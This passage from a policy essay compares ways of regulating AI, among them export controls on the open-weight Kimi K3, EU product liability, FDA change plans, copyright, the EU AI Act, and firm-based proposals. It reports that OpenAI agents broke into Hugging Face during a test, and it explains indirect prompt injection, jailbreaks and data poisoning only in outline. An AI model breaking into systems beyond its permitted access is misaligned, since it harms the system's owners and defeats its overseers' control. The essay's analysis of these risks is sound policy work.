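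On July 27 Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who denied that the company had ever asked for a ban on open-weight models. Amodei agreed with much of the letter and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would protect companies like Anthropic from competition but do nothing about criminals. He was more worried that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful models and never publish them.

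Amodei asked for three measures instead: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei admitted that the tests would have to be global to work, and thought China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

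Anthropic would gain commercially from the first two measures, since they would slow its Chinese rivals. The argument for testing is stronger because it applies to Anthropic's own models. It also accounts for the fact that released weights cannot be recalled, without assuming that open models are always dangerous. Testing before release is useful for a closed model, but for an open model it is the last chance to act. A mandatory test achieves little unless someone can stop the release, and Amodei's statement does not say in detail what should happen when an open model fails.

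Albergotti (2026) takes a more relaxed view. In *AI is just software*, he suggests replacing "AI" with "software" in an argument to see whether it still sounds alarming. Software has often developed fastest when it was free and open, and companies made money from what they built around it. Governments can't stop software at the border, and Albergotti does not expect export controls to prevent distillation. He thinks the answer to cyberattacks and bioterrorism is stronger defences.

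K3 supports the point about borders, since a file that takes an afternoon to download can cross any of them. The advice about defences is good for cyberattacks, because software makers can often fix a flaw within days or weeks, but it is much less convincing for biology. Amodei argues that a capable model might help somebody make a dangerous virus quickly from materials that are easy to get, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years at best. Classifying a model as software does not determine which of these dangers it creates or how quickly people could respond.

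The disagreement about attackers and defenders is partly factual, and the answer may differ by field. The letter's signatories may be right about cybersecurity if defenders use their months of warning well, and Amodei may be right about biology. Testing a model's abilities cannot show how fast hospitals and software companies will react.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at chokepoints after a model's weights are published. The most obvious chokepoints would be resources that the weights don't include, such as the chips a developer needs to train a successor or a user needs to run K3 at scale. Large hosting companies are easy to identify, and governments can tell them whom to serve. Provider accounts are another chokepoint, because a competitor needs them to distil a closed model. None of these controls would recall a copy, and a criminal group that rents one server for a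 few hours could probably avoid most of them.

### What Washington and Beijing had done by December

The US government responded mainly by restricting chips. Its November rule requires licences for chips that would give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power in foreign data centres. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. On November 24 the Commerce Department also added seven companies in Southeast Asia to its trade blacklist because it suspected them of diverting AI chips to China. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) names a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six affiliates of Megaspeed, but not Moonshot. These measures may delay the next Kimi model, but they do not affect copies of K3 that people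 already have.

In July Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators about tighter controls. Chinese companies had reason to worry because free downloads had helped them win customers abroad.

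On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft export control list that includes 23 AI technologies. The list would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. It would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporting technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities would require a licence.

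The draft is much less strict on open models. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) report that companies could publish restricted AI technology as open source under a nearly automatic licence. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it over the internet would not. The US rule of January 2025 also left such access uncontrolled, whereas the US order of June 2026 treated it as an export.

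The ministry said it wanted to encourage open-source cooperation as well as prevent misuse. Letting companies publish weights so easily seems at odds with the second aim, because nobody can reverse publication. The draft may also be hard to apply to general-purpose models. Moonshot presents K3 as a model for programming and office work, but it can also attempt exploits. Officials would have to decide whether such a model contains banned technology for writing malicious code, restricted technology for finding flaws, or neither.

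Public consultation on the draft closed on November 15, and exporters had to register some transfers from the day the draft was published. The controls would not cover technology that companies had already made public, so they would not apply to K3's published weights.

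## Existing software rules applied to models

The fourth claim for distinct controls is that the existing rules are not enough. Export controls cannot recall Kimi K3, but software is also subject to security practice, product liability, medical-device law and copyright, and each of these tests the claim. Such rules can apply to the weights file, the product that contains it, or the way someone uses it.

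### Security practice

Lai and Spring, two officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023) that AI "is a type of software system". They thought AI developers were neglecting basic precautions and should adopt these first. One of their examples is model files. Safer formats store only numbers and labels, but others can also store program instructions, which a computer may run when it opens the file. A downloaded file could then install malicious software before anyone uses the model.

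Most familiar security practices work for models up to a point.

| Practice | With ordinary software | With a model | Where it strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Only authorised staff can reach the source code | Only authorised staff can reach the weights and training data | Customers can distil abilities from the answers without reaching the file |
| Signed or verified files | Users check that they have the file its maker released | Users do the same | The check succeeds even if the training data was bad |
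| Supply-chain records | A list of the libraries in a program | A list of the libraries, earlier models and data behind a model | The list does not show what the data did to the weights |
| Vulnerability reporting | Each flaw gets an identifier and usually a patch | Researchers can report a jailbreak in the same way | A jailbreak may work only some of the time, and on several companies' models |

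The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) includes versions of all four. It calls for developers to publish a hash of each model component they share. Changing a single weight would change the hash, so a user can detect tampering after release. But a hash can't reveal data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, because the developer would be hashing a model that was already poisoned.

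The code therefore calls for developers to record where and when they obtained public training data. If somebody later reports that a website was poisoned, the developer can check whether its model was trained on data from that site. A software company similarly uses its list of libraries to find which of its products contain a faulty one. The company can then replace the library, but deleting a web page from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

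Lai and Spring also point out that attackers can sometimes extract training data from a trained model. A cautious policy would therefore restrict access to a model as strictly as access to its training data. A hospital that trained a model on patient records, for example, would apply its existing access rules for those records to the model's weights.

### Patching and retraining

Once programmers know which line of code contains a flaw, as with the FFmpeg flaw, they can change that line and test the parts of the program that depend on it. They usually can't fix an unwanted behaviour in a model this way, because no single line of code contains it.

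The AND/OR program shows the difficulty on a small scale. Suppose it computes OR with the weights (1, 1, −0.5), and its owner decides that it should output 0 for (1, 1). In ordinary code, a programmer would add a line for that one case. Because the output was too high, Rosenblatt's training rule instead subtracts each input from its weight and subtracts 1 from b, so the weights become (0, 0, −1.5). The program now outputs 0 for (1, 1), but also for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which it used to get right.

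More training won't help, because no choice of the three weights gives all four correct answers. To output 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), the program needs b ≤ 0 and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0. Adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. To output 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b > 0 and contradict the first sum.

A larger network can learn this pattern easily. But it uses the same weights for many tasks, so retraining it to stop one behaviour may change others. The precise edits that work in small networks are not yet reliable in large language models.

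Developers therefore often put the correction outside the model. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was more like a line of code that a programmer adds to fix a bug, but unlike an ordinary patch, it did not stop the jailbreak every time.

The UK code allows for these problems. Developers have to provide security patches only "where possible", and need a plan for when they can't. They should treat a major update as a new model and test its security again. Companies that use somebody else's model have to repeat the evaluations themselves. Software companies also test major updates, but they can often concentrate on the parts that changed, whereas a developer who has retrained a model can't be sure which parts those are.

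### A separate code for AI

The UK government justified a separate code of practice by saying that AI "has distinct differences to software". It listed data poisoning, the opacity of models, different ways of managing data, and indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and a model that reads it follows them.

Attackers exploited older software in a similar way, by typing database commands into form fields meant for names. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text, so developers can reduce the risk but have no equally dependable fix.

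ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the British code into a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It adopted the standard on December 8, 2025, with almost the same provisions and the same rationale. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026, to withdraw any conflicting standards.

CISA and the UK government disagree less than their wording suggests. Lai and Spring, writing for CISA, accept that some problems are particular to AI, such as specially altered inputs that make a car's software misread its surroundings. They argue that these matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also break into the computer that runs it. The British government describes its code as an addendum to a general code for software. Replacing "AI" with "software", as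 in Albergotti's test, gives 11 of the code's 13 principles titles that would suit a payroll program. The other two mention models.

Lai and Spring are probably right about what developers should do first, and the British code is a better guide to what they should do next. But their advice and the code both deal mostly with protecting a system from attackers, so a criminal group could follow every provision, keep its copy of K3 secure and still use it to attack a hospital.

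One provision comes closer to addressing dangerous capabilities, as it calls for developers to manage the risk from functions that a system does not need. A software company can leave out a module it doesn't need, but a company that wants a general-purpose model to summarise letters also gets the model's programming skills. It can restrict what the model may do, for instance by giving it no tools, but it can't get a version without those skills.

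Security practice applies to confidential weights and to the product around them, but it does little to control how the model is used. Keeping weights secret also does not replace ordinary containment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, mentions that OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face that summer. The incident, in July, involved a closed model.

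### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. Lawyers argued for years about whether the EU's first product liability law, from 1985, covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* ends that argument by including software in its definition of a product.

The preamble to the European Union's directive lists AI systems as a kind of software and treats their providers as manufacturers. The directive applies whether the software is stored on a device or accessed over the internet, so it covers hosted models, which American export lawyers struggled to classify in June 2026.

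A bare file of weights is a harder case because the preamble excludes information, including "the mere source code of software", and digital files as such, except those that control machines such as 3D printers. A court could treat weights as only a file until somebody runs them, or as part of the software.

The question may matter little in practice, because the directive also covers components, including intangible ones. Suppose a company builds an AI model into a talking doll, and the doll tells a child to do something dangerous. The toy company would be liable if the doll was defective. The model's developer could also be liable if a defect in the model was the cause.

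Free and open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. If that exemption applied, only the toy company would be liable. Moonshot probably could not use it for K3, because although the download is free of charge, Moonshot also sells access to the model. K3's licence also restricts large hosting companies, while the preamble describes open-source software as software anyone can freely use.

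### Defects that nobody foresaw

Under product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and no one has to read a model's weights to apply that test. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the injured person shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. These rules sensibly place part of the burden of a model's opacity on the manufacturer.

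The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning or to acquire new features. The preamble states that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm from a product designed "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". This fits a product that keeps learning after its sale better than a language model with fixed weights, but a court might also apply it to a model that gains abilities from new tools.

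Companies are not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, a defence that could be important for models. The standard is objective, so a developer that tested a model with a poor prompt and a small token limit could not rely on its own ignorance if better methods already existed. Later knowledge also counts while the manufacturer still controls the product. Countries may depart from this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

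Control also determines who is responsible for repairs. A company that can still supply updates remains liable for harm caused by the lack of a necessary safety update. The provider of a hosted model clearly has that power. Moonshot can publish a safer version of K3 but cannot make anyone install it, and courts will have to decide whether that counts as control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes its manufacturer. This could apply to a company that fine-tunes an open model and removes its safeguards.

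### The limits of compensation

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves. If criminals used K3 to attack a small company's network, the company could not claim.

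A patient harmed when someone used a model to attack a hospital could in principle claim compensation, but would have to show that the model was defective. Courts consider foreseeable misuse, but the examples in the directive's preamble are inattentive machine operators and children, who are very different from a criminal gang. The directive is much better suited to a health chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose than to a model that someone uses in an attack.

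It also applies only once a product is on the market or in service, so it would probably not cover an accident during a developer's internal tests. Stanciuc reports that the Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability act to cover testing and development. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while centre-right members argued that the EU AI Act was enough.

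The revised product rules apply to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, and each of the 27 member states must write them into national law. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress.

Germany has since passed its law, which covers apps, software and AI systems from December 9, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria is late, and its government had not yet put a bill before parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. People generally cannot rely on a directive in a lawsuit against a private company until their country has adopted it, so the same chatbot may be subject to different rules in Germany and Austria for a while.

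### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many such devices before sale. If a later change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, the maker normally has to apply again. This is manageable for a program that changes every few years, but the maker of a model may want to retrain it whenever new data arrives and might need a new application each time.

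In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for devices that use AI in December 2024.

1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for making it, including the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results the new version must achieve.
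3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for strokes in brain scans, and plans to retrain it for a new type of scanner. On a fixed set of scans from 300 stroke patients, the old version finds 276 strokes (92%) and the retrained version finds 282 (94%). That net gain of 6 could include 11 newly detected strokes and 5 that only the old version found. A good protocol would therefore set separate minimum scores for different groups of patients and types of stroke, as well as a limit on false alarms. If the retrained version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. The company also couldn't use the plan to add tumour detection, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

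The old rules were not quite sufficient, but an amendment that mostly extends them was enough. The same agency applies the same standard of safety and effectiveness, and Congress wrote the provision for medical devices in general, not only for AI. Officials can now approve a method for producing versions that do not exist yet. This suits retraining well, because nobody could review a retrained model by reading a list of changed lines.

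The method would be hard to extend to general-purpose models. A program that detects strokes has one task, and doctors can establish the right answers. Nobody could write a similar plan for everything Claude Mythos Preview can do, which includes writing exploits, an ability Anthropic did not set out to give it. The FDA also regulates a product for its stated medical purpose, not the weights themselves. It would not normally review a general chatbot that used the same weights if the maker did not offer the chatbot for medical use.

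### Copyright and licences

Software companies usually use copyright to control copies they have already distributed. US courts have protected object code since the 1980s, largely because it is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote. A model's weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote, and US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about an AI-generated picture. Developers do choose the data and the training method, but it is doubtful whether those choices count as authorship of the weights.

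Copyright does not protect purely functional things. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that model weights may be purely functional, and conclude that copyright largely does not cover either weights or model outputs. If they are right, many licences for open-weight models are weaker than they look. A licence permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, so if copyright does not apply, nobody needs the permission and its conditions lose most of their force.

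Developers can also rely on contracts, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. A company that accepted Moonshot's licence when it downloaded K3 may be bound by its terms, but one that got the file from somebody else might not be, at least in the United States. Some American courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law lets anyone copy.

Terms against distillation have the same problem. A customer may promise not to train a competing model on a hosted model's answers, but if the customer posts those answers online, a competitor who never agreed to the terms can use them. Henderson and Lemley think courts are even less likely to enforce terms designed to stop competitors than terms against harmful uses.

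By late 2024 no developer had asked a court for damages or an order to enforce such terms, although some had suspended accounts. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion forbids harassment, but people still used open image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, and Henderson and Lemley found no lawsuits by the developers. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the owners of websites that had misused open models in this way. That case concerned the website owners' conduct and did not depend on anyone owning the weights.

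Some lawmakers rely on licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to put hidden labels in AI-generated content and to require their licensees to keep the labelling system working. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the system must revoke the licence within 96 hours. If the developer hosts the model, it can also close the licensee's account, but it can't stop downloaded weights from working.

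Trade-secret law can protect weights that a company keeps confidential, but not weights it has published. A developer can usually use copyright to restrict copying of a published program, but may have no equivalent right over a published model. This difference supports the case for distinct controls.

Giving developers such a right would have drawbacks. Henderson and Lemley warn that restrictive terms can discourage honest research and limit competition. They admit that without such terms developers would have fewer ways to prevent misuse, but they still prefer that legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid.

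## The EU AI Act and proposals to regulate firms or uses instead

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build on them. A developer can have duties for a large model before anyone has used it, and even before its training ends. This makes the Act the fullest legal test so far of the case for distinct controls. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI by the risk of what people did with it. A model that can write poems, rank job applicants and look for software flaws doesn't fit into a single category of use. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act*, the Parliament and the national governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models.

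Some critics would go back to regulating uses. Others would regulate the firms that develop the most advanced models.

### Models and systems

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions* reproduces the definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a component that can go into many such systems. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 is a model, while a chatbot that runs on it is a system, as is a bank's loan-assessment program that uses it. Anthropic is responsible for the model, and the maker of the loan program is responsible for that program. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model has both sets of duties.

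The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Some models that don't meet these criteria may still qualify, while a model that can only transcribe speech does not, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

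The AI Act applies whether a developer publishes a model's weights, hosts the model or installs it on a customer's computers, because each counts as placing the model on the market. A company outside the EU has the same duties if it supplies the model in the EU. Unlike American lawyers in June 2026, European officials therefore don't have to decide whether a hosted model crosses a border when somebody sends it a question.

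The definition has a gap. *Recital 97*, part of the Act's preamble, excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market. Yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The Commission partly closes the gap by saying that the provider must assess a high-risk model throughout its life, starting with its main training run, but this helps only if the developer eventually puts the model on the market.

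### The presumption of systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could seriously harm health, safety, security or fundamental rights across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the duties at each level.

| Training compute | Usual status | Main duties |
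|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 operations | Not a general-purpose model | None under this chapter |
| 10^23 to 10^25 | General-purpose model | Document the model for officials and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| Over 10^25 | General-purpose model with systemic risk | All of the above, plus evaluate the model (including by simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights and equipment |

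A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each weight and each token of training text. The larger version of Llama 3 has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

a little below the threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so it would have crossed the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Developers have trained several recent models on more text than that, so K3 is probably above it.

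A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. Companies reserve chips in advance, so they may know this before training starts. The developer may use test results or forecasts to argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Compute thus has a smaller role than in the US export rule of 2025. Officials use it to decide which developers to question first, and can then reach a different conclusion based on evidence about capabilities.

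The guidelines do not let a developer avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission counts safeguards toward meeting the duties but still treats the underlying model as risky. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they would presumably have the same status in Europe, whereas the US Commerce Department let one back on the market before the other.

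Like the US export rule, the Act compares each model with the most advanced ones. The European Commission expects the required level of capability to rise over time, so the developer of a dangerous model may be able to argue after a year or two that the model no longer belongs in the top class.

### Open models and modified models

Providers of open models need not prepare the technical documents or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The reasoning is that published weights and documentation already provide transparency. The exemption applies only if anyone is free to use, change and redistribute the model without payment, and the guidelines exclude licences that impose extra terms above a certain scale. K3's licence requires large hosting companies to reach an agreement with its developer, Moonshot, so K3 would probably not qualify.

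The Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to those with systemic risk. This makes sense because someone still has to test a published model to learn what it can do. But the duty to guard a model's weights against theft is poorly suited to published models, since anyone can download them.

Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies somebody else's model also becomes a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3×10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

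The Commission admits that few modifications reach this limit at present. The fine-tuning that changed Dolphin's answers about Taiwan took roughly a thousandth of what the limit allows. A high limit spares thousands of harmless companies from paperwork, but it ignores the content of the training, as did the 25% allowance in the US export rule. The limit is only indicative, though, so the Commission could still decide that a small modification had changed the risk significantly.

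### The position in December 2026

The model rules have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model taken off the market, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

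The EU delayed other parts of the Act through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Garrigues, a Spanish law firm. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit until December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices until August 2028, partly because European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards on high-risk systems. The rules on general-purpose models kept their original dates, according to the National Law Review. For now, the EU can enforce its rules on models but not its rules on most high-risk uses, which is roughly the reverse of the original 2021 plan.

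The AI Office began enforcement by sending its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

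The AI Office may struggle to check what providers report. Stan (2026) writes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Self-reporting is a serious problem for a law based on capability, because a developer can run a weak test and honestly report a low score.

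### Regulating uses

The best-known argument for regulating uses is Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper in which Anderljung and colleagues described the unexpected-capabilities problem. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Neither has a fixed purpose that an inspector could approve, and nobody can guarantee that a buyer won't use one to write a blackmail threat. He argues that a law demanding such a guarantee for models can work only by keeping the full model from nearly everyone and offering the public a narrow service instead.

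Howard then argues that employees of a few companies would still have the full model, as would anyone able to train one or willing to steal one. If AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear, these groups would gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to supervise them. Stopping others from catching up would require surveillance of personal computers, since people can pool their machines over the internet to train a model. Howard concludes that the policy would either fail or concentrate power dangerously.

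Howard would instead hold people liable for harmful uses, require disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and require safety checks before the riskiest connections. In a 2024 statement quoted by Willison (2024), Howard added that only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to build general-purpose tools if their creators were liable for every misuse. IEEE Spectrum's *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* (February 2026) likewise argues that nobody can police copies of a model and that harm occurs when people use one.

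The argument about power deserves more attention than it usually gets. In June 2026 a US official chose the hundred or so organisations that could use Mythos 5, by criteria the public could not see. Howard had predicted that sort of outcome three years earlier. The claim that almost any large company could train its own leading model has held up less well. Howard put the cost at about $100 million, but by 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

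The Hugging Face incident complicates Howard's view that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself. If a test counts as a use, then a rule on uses has to apply inside the laboratory before release, which makes it hard to distinguish from a rule on models.

Criminals present a different difficulty because a fine or prison sentence comes after the harm, if the police find the culprit at all, and will not deter somebody who plans to die in the attack. Howard's best answer is to secure the things criminals need. For example, if machines that print DNA could produce a dangerous virus, governments should secure those machines, which Howard considers a far smaller and less invasive job than restricting the world's computers. Use rules of this kind work before the harm and also protect against people who never use AI. They help less when an attacker needs only a computer and a connection to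 somebody else's network.

Rules on uses can also burden far more people than rules on models. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required companies to write impact assessments whenever AI could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write one, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. The bill's definition could have covered millions of harmless uses. Users also can't do much about a fault from training, such as a tendency to deceive, because they have no good way to detect it.

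### Resilience instead of limits on spread

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is mostly not a property of a model. They broadened this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet, powerful technologies that changed society over decades because people and organisations adopted them gradually. They contrast a policy of nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful models, with one of resilience, which prepares society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whoever has them.

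They oppose nonproliferation because it is hard to enforce and because its failures can do more damage. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, a flaw in one model can affect a huge number of customers at once. Defenders elsewhere will also have had little practice with the technology when a dangerous model leaks. Resilience includes better defences for common targets of attack, such as email systems and software updates, along with incident reporting and whistleblower protection so that governments learn about problems early.

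The release of Kimi K3 supports their position on enforcement, because no Western government could have stopped it. The forecast of gradual change is less reassuring, since it mainly concerns adoption by businesses and public services. A hospital may take years to replace an old computer system, but a criminal group can try a new model the day it comes out. Defences such as stockpiles, disease surveillance and hardened infrastructure also take years to build, as Anthropic (2026) notes in its proposal for a US law on advanced AI. A government that prefers resilience might still want to limit the spread of a few abilities in the meantime.

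Supporters and opponents of distinct controls now also agree on the value of resilience. Half of Anthropic's proposal is about it, including faster repair of software flaws and a requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA check what customers order. The two sides could pass most of that half together.

### Regulating firms

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan want the law to cover companies that develop the most advanced AI. Their illustrative text covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year or plan to this year. Small companies are automatically exempt, and officials need to monitor a handful of firms instead of thousands of models.

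Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with bank regulation. Once a drug has left the factory, its manufacturer can do little to make that batch more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve each product. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight by changing how it manages its money, so regulators supervise the bank. A hosted model is more like the bank's product, because its provider can change the safeguards and tools around it at any time.

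Some dangers are not tied to a particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Other dangers come from combining models. A company could have one model that carries out long tasks well but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass a test on its own even though the two would fail if tested together.

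Regulating firms also avoids having to define when an altered model becomes a new one. The EU treats everything a provider does after the main training run as part of the same model, and applies a separate test to changes made by anyone else. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a covered company would report at regular intervals any major new capability in anything it is training, storing or running. They add that a law covering only models with dangerous capabilities would reward developers for not looking for those capabilities.

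These are good reasons to supervise the largest developers as organisations, but weaker reasons to ignore models, since a regulator would mostly ask such a company what its models can do. The more serious objection is that a billion-dollar test misses a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous capabilities spread to many firms, rules for the largest ones would still be necessary but might not be enough, and that they have no very good answer for the rest. Distillation and published weights make this spread more likely, because both let a company get a capable model for far less than a billion dollars.

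### Laws that combine compute and company size

California has combined a threshold for models with one for firms. Its earlier bill, SB 1047, relied on the size and cost of a model's training, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside testing or let the state stop a release, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

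Anthropic proposed a stricter mixture in June 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations, or designation | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Company size | Any | Over $500 million in revenue for most duties | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Outside testing | The AI Office can evaluate a model | Not required | Required |
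| Power to stop a model | Yes | No | Several options |

The proposal would apply only to companies that meet both the compute and size tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as likely to be covered. Covered companies would publish a risk report every six months on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The report would include models that a company uses only internally if they are substantially riskier than the ones it sells, so the proposal covers some of what Recital 97 leaves out.

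An independent evaluator would see the uncensored report, examine the company's most capable models and publish its own view. Companies might pick the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones at random in important cases. Its options for stopping a model include letting an agency ban new releases if the required evaluation was missing or had found a significant risk of catastrophe, though the agency might have to persuade a court first. Limits like these would have answered much of the criticism of the June order. Anthropic has an obvious interest in rules it already largely follows, but the proposal would also give outsiders power over the company, which few firms ask for.

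In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went further and outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Blocking training would also protect against theft and accidents inside a laboratory, which a ban on release cannot prevent. A compulsory wait is harder to defend if foreign competitors are close behind and do not wait too.

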